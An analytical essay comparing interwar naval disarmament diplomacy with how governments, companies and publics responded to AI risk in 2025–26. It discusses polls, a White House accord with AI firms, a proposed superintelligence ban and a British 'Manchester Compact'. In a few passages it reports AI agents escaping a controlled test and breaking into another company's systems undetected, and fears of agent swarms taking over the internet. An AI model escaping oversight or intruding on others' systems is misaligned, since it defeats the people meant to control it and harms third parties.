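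Other events probably did more to ruin the moderates. The occupation of Manchuria made the army popular, which the navy envied, and the depression discredited Hamaguchi's economic policies. Assassins killed one prime minister who had supported the London treaty and another who had inherited it. In December 1934 Grew described liberal thought in Japan as "inarticulate and largely impotent" and called the idea that a little foreign encouragement would bring it to power "thoroughly mistaken".

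Grew also thought that American peace opinion was doing harm. An American senator had recently suggested granting Japan parity to avoid a war, and Japanese newspapers spread the remark widely as evidence that pacifists would control American policy. In another paper, published by the U.S. State Department, his embassy argued that such statements had encouraged the belief that Japan could win parity, as had the depression and Stimson's refusal to recognize the conquest of Manchuria, which Washington never backed with action. Grew wrote that belligerent American speeches were no better, because they inflamed the Japanese public. He recommended saying little and building the navy up to the treaty limits. He had argued for a strong fleet for some time, so he was inclined to find evidence for it, but he had no obvious reason to invent what Japanese newspapers printed.

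Grew's predictions were less reliable. He admitted that Japan had "burned her bridges" by rousing the public for parity, yet he expected its leaders to reshape opinion once they saw that the Americans would not yield. The government was spending about 47 per cent of its budget on the army and navy and could hardly afford a race. In June 1935 he reported that several senior admirals, including Kobayashi Seizō and Nomura Kichisaburō, wanted to put off serious talks for a year or two. They hoped the younger officers would meanwhile realize that Japan could not outbuild the United States. Grew thought the hard-liners also favoured delay because they expected American pacifists or Congress to cut the American building programme first. He supposed that Navy Minister Ōsumi sided with the hard-liners partly for tactical reasons, but that is hard to believe because Ōsumi retired the treaty's supporters.

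Congress did not cut the programme. In 1934 it had authorized more than a hundred ships over eight years, which gave the moderate admirals the argument Grew said they needed, but they still did not prevail. Hull hoped that Japan would soon return and ask for limits, but it did not. Craigie's gentler approach might have worked no better, since by then most of the officers who could have used his argument inside the navy were retired or outnumbered. In December 1936, with the treaties about to lapse, Grew doubted that Japanese naval officials would reveal their new building programme, which included the *Yamato* and the *Musashi*, the largest battleships ever built.

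## Governments and public concern about AI risk, 2025–26

In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is a program that carries out a long task by itself. In September Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, published an essay asking for slower AI development. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the internet. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him and asked for government help with "international coordination".

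In 2025–26, as in 1921, many people wanted to slow an expensive race, and governments distrusted their rivals. Historians can use the diaries of Lodge and Roosevelt to learn what Harding wanted, but nobody outside the governments of 2026 can yet read their private papers. Speeches, official statements and news reports document what leaders said and to whom, but historians have to infer the leaders' motives, mostly from timing and wording.

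### What Americans told pollsters

Interwar leaders had to guess at public opinion from newspapers and letters, but American politicians could read several polls in September 2026 alone. The table gives results from Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questions in the table are close paraphrases.

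| Poll of American adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September, 1,277 people | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | Is it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or to keep a lead over other countries? | Safely 73%, lead 23% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 people | Is AI in the United States developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, too slowly 8%, about right 27% |
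| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

The answers depend on whether the question mentions a drawback. Few people would choose to develop AI irresponsibly, so the Reuters/Ipsos question about keeping a lead makes safety an easy choice. A Politico poll summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Respondents were split, although 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. American voters would therefore probably accept a wide range of safety rules at home. Their win-set for international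 limits is harder to judge, because none of these results shows how they would feel about limits that also bound China.

People also worry about different things. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm by themselves. A government could therefore satisfy many people with rules against misuse, much as Hughes and Root offered rules for submarines instead of abolishing them.

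Politicians have some reason to compete for these voters. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of President Donald Trump's handling of AI. But 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle it well, and Democrats led Republicans by only two points.

### Trump, the White House accord and Congress

Trump had opposed AI regulation since returning to office in January 2025, when he revoked his predecessor's order on oversight. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September 2026 he blamed "negative forces" for predictions of AI disaster but was not against some guardrails. The next day he posted that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He added that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

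On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems worked as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

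In November Trump told *60 Minutes* that he did not "mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats. But he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

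Trump therefore changed his mind less than the headlines suggest. He had accepted some guardrails the day before he called the danger a hoax, and he still opposed strong regulation after the television interview. He argued throughout that limits would help China. Signing the accord was still a change, because it treated the risks as real.

The accord's immediate audience was the companies that had to carry it out, but voters were probably more important. Trump presented it to reporters on the White House driveway five weeks before the midterm elections, with the executives behind him. When a reporter asked whether his support for data centres, which many communities opposed, might hurt Republicans, he said the companies would make those communities "happy". If he was responding to public concern, his response required little of the companies and left his policy of rapid development intact.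 Harding, also under public pressure, offered to scrap thirty capital ships.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with any system showing the warning signs it lists, and would pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by early December. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

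Sanders and Casar were addressing voters as well as legislators. Borah did the same in 1921, but he asked only for a conference. Stopping an industry is much harder to vote for, and it goes further than most people want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent preferred slowing down. An ambitious bill may still make a narrower one look moderate, though nobody has shown that Sanders and Casar intended this.

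### Burnham's proposed compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament, that humans must always keep control of AI. He feared a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Britain was due to lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wanted its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), lists four aims:

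- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham based his case on expert advice. In the statement, he cited no opinion poll and did not claim that the British public had demanded a compact. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had sent him a letter dated 29 November. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the institute's director and research director wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on the afternoon of his appearance.

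Burnham was therefore starting the publicity himself, which is one sign of mobilizing opinion but not evidence that he exaggerated the danger. A prime minister who had just received such a letter would have had good reason to publish it, and Burnham told the committee that the institute was not certain of its forecast. He also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the department that pays British pensions and benefits, which gave voters a more immediate reason to care. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports both remarks.

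Burnham openly addressed other governments and the companies. Two days earlier, he had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to call Altman. He also offered foreign governments the institute's help. Britain has expertise to share, since the institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart. But most of the leading companies are American, so Burnham cannot slow them without Washington's cooperation.

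The compact may also help Burnham hold off domestic legislation. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British AI bill, and Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Coolidge similarly hoped in 1927 that a conference would hold off Congress. But Burnham may simply believe that national rules would achieve little while other countries had none, and his public statements cannot establish his motive.

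### China's public position

Chinese leaders have presented themselves as supporters of international AI governance. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation and warned that a few countries and companies might monopolize the technology. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted Trump's September 2026 dismissal of the risks with the worries of Europe and China. China has regulated public chatbots since 2023, so Trump oversimplified when he said that it has no restrictions like those his critics want, though much of that regulation concerns what chatbots may say.

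Li aimed the proposal at other governments, especially, it seems, poorer countries that fear exclusion. The proposal also contrasts China with the United States, which would bear much of the blame if it refused to cooperate. It is unclear whether Chinese leaders would accept limits on their own most capable AI systems. Japan's navy called for disarmament in 1934 while planning to leave the naval treaties, so a government's support for limits in principle is weak evidence of what it would sign.

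Foreigners will also find it hard to influence China through its public, because the government controls the press and decides how much of a foreign appeal people hear. A poll showing that Chinese citizens were worried about AI would be useful, but it would not show that they could make their government compromise.

### The four uses without a published figure

One of the four uses of opinion, tying one's hands to a published figure, is plainly missing from the AI debate. The White House accord mentions "four layers of controls and auditing", and Burnham has four aims, but neither sets a limit that newspaper readers could remember as they remembered the 5:5:3 naval ratio. If the G20 adopts weak wording, Burnham can still say that it meets his aims. The lack of a fixed figure makes agreement easier, but it also means he cannot tell other governments that his public would punish him for accepting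 less.

He has a better chance of reaching the public in another country. Americans already support independent safety standards by 86 per cent to 9, so he does not need to persuade them that the risk exists. His speech could encourage American legislators who agree with him, which Putnam would call reverberation. It could also provoke a backlash, since Trump already says the demand for limits benefits a foreign rival.

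A leader can also use public concern to overrule opponents at home. Sanders and Casar need that concern to overcome the president and the industry. Burnham's opponents are harder to identify, but he has announced a cabinet committee on AI. He will chair it, which gives him more control over departments that might disagree.

Who gets blamed for failure will matter more as the November 2027 G20 summit approaches. If most members accept the compact and the United States refuses, Burnham can tell voters that he tried, and Trump can say that he refused to let China win. Both could satisfy their own supporters without a treaty, as Coolidge and Baldwin expected to do at Geneva.

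### Counting warships and measuring AI

Hughes could name every ship he wanted to scrap, and a navy could not get a ship back after sinking or dismantling it. A battleship took years to build in a yard that people could see, and its tonnage gave a fair idea of its strength. The Washington treaty provided for no inspectors, because the powers thought they could discover serious cheating without them.

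An AI model is a file that its owner can copy, so deleting one copy does not prove that no others exist. A company can also use a powerful model internally for months without announcing it. Even developers cannot always tell what their models can do. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not know at first that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

Computing power is the closest AI equivalent of tonnage. Advanced chips can be counted, and the data centres that house them would be hard to hide because they are huge and use so much electricity. A treaty could limit how much computing power a company uses to train one model. But researchers keep finding ways to get better results from the same chips, so a fixed limit would gradually permit more capable systems. Naval negotiators had a milder version of this problem when they tried to compare old ships with new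 ones, and Hoover never produced his yardstick for doing so.

Governments in 2026 have therefore begun with inspection and left limits for later. Both the accord and the proposed compact rely on outside experts to check what companies are doing. Starting with inspection makes sense because nobody can enforce a limit on something that can't be measured, but an audit excites the public much less than a list of battleships to be scrapped. Hughes's offer also persuaded foreign governments because it would have scrapped so many of his own country's ships. An equivalent today might be an American promise to stop a named training project if Chinese developers stopped one too, with some way for each side to verify that the other had stopped.

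Ownership is the other large difference. In 1921 each government owned its fleet and could order it scrapped. Companies own the most capable American AI systems, so a president who signed a treaty would need a law or the companies' cooperation to carry it out. In Putnam's terms, the companies are now part of ratification, as the Japanese navy was. It helps that there are few companies, and six signatures were enough for the accord.

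Amodei and Altman have asked for restraint, whereas American shipbuilders secretly paid Shearer to oppose it. AI companies' political spending may still conflict with their public statements. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, who opposes strong regulation. The gift came before Altman's call for restraint and, unlike Shearer's fees, appears in public records. The couple's motives are unclear from the gift alone, but it is a reason to watch what companies do in Congress as well as what they publish.

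AI may also leave little time for diplomacy. Amodei's period of six to twelve months ends in September 2027, two months before the G20 summit at which Burnham hopes to sign his compact. If Amodei is even roughly right, a slow and careful negotiation could finish too late to prevent the danger.

### Whether arousing fear is manipulation

Trump and his allies say the alarm about AI is manufactured. Sacks has called its promoters a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested the September warnings were a coordinated operation connected with the elections and with competition from open-source AI. Costly safety rules might hurt large companies less than the makers of open-source models, which anyone can download.

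The suspicion about motives is reasonable. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. They may expect the rules to hurt their competitors more, or they may be frightened. Anthropic warned in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning could put off investors, which suggests the fear is sincere. But it is only modest evidence, because lawyers fill such documents with warnings to protect companies from lawsuits.

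The polls suggest that public concern about AI predated the September campaign. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 69 per cent had followed the companies' calls for slower development, so the campaign may have directed existing worries towards loss of control. Interwar leaders also often directed worries that the public already had.

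Whether this is manipulation depends on what people are told and whether they can check it. When Hoover exposed Shearer, he accepted open propaganda but condemned secret payments, and that distinction is useful here. Amodei signed his essay and the AI Security Institute published its reasons, so readers can dispute both. A leader who left out the experts' uncertainty would be harder to defend, even if he was right about the danger. Burnham told the committee about the institute's doubts but omitted them from the quotation in his press release, which simply says that the world is approaching a "dangerous tipping point".

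### Fear as a reason to race

Arousing fear can also backfire. If people believe that AI will be very powerful, they may conclude that their country must build it before a rival does. Trump makes this argument about China, and Wilson used a similar one for a larger fleet in 1919. The divided answers in the Politico poll suggest that many voters find Trump's argument persuasive. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reports that more than a third of Americans already believed China was ahead.

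The reply is that battleships threatened only the enemy, so having more of them could make a country safer, but an AI system that escaped human control would also threaten the country that built it, even if that country finished first. Altman took this view when he wrote that competitive pressure should not justify "recklessness".

This reply works only for people who fear loss of control. Those who mainly fear that someone will use AI as a weapon have better reason to want their own country ahead, and in the Quinnipiac poll more people were worried about human misuse. A leader who wants limits therefore has to be careful about which fear he encourages. Warnings about Chinese hackers or AI-designed weapons may win attention quickly, but they also strengthen the case for racing. Warnings about losing control support a treaty better, because rival governments share that danger.

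However, countries that fear a rival can still reach an agreement with it. American admirals feared Japan throughout the 1920s, and the ratio reassured them because it limited the Japanese fleet too. Trump's objection to falling behind China applies most strongly to limits that only Americans would obey, and it would be much weaker if China had also accepted the limits and American inspectors could check compliance.
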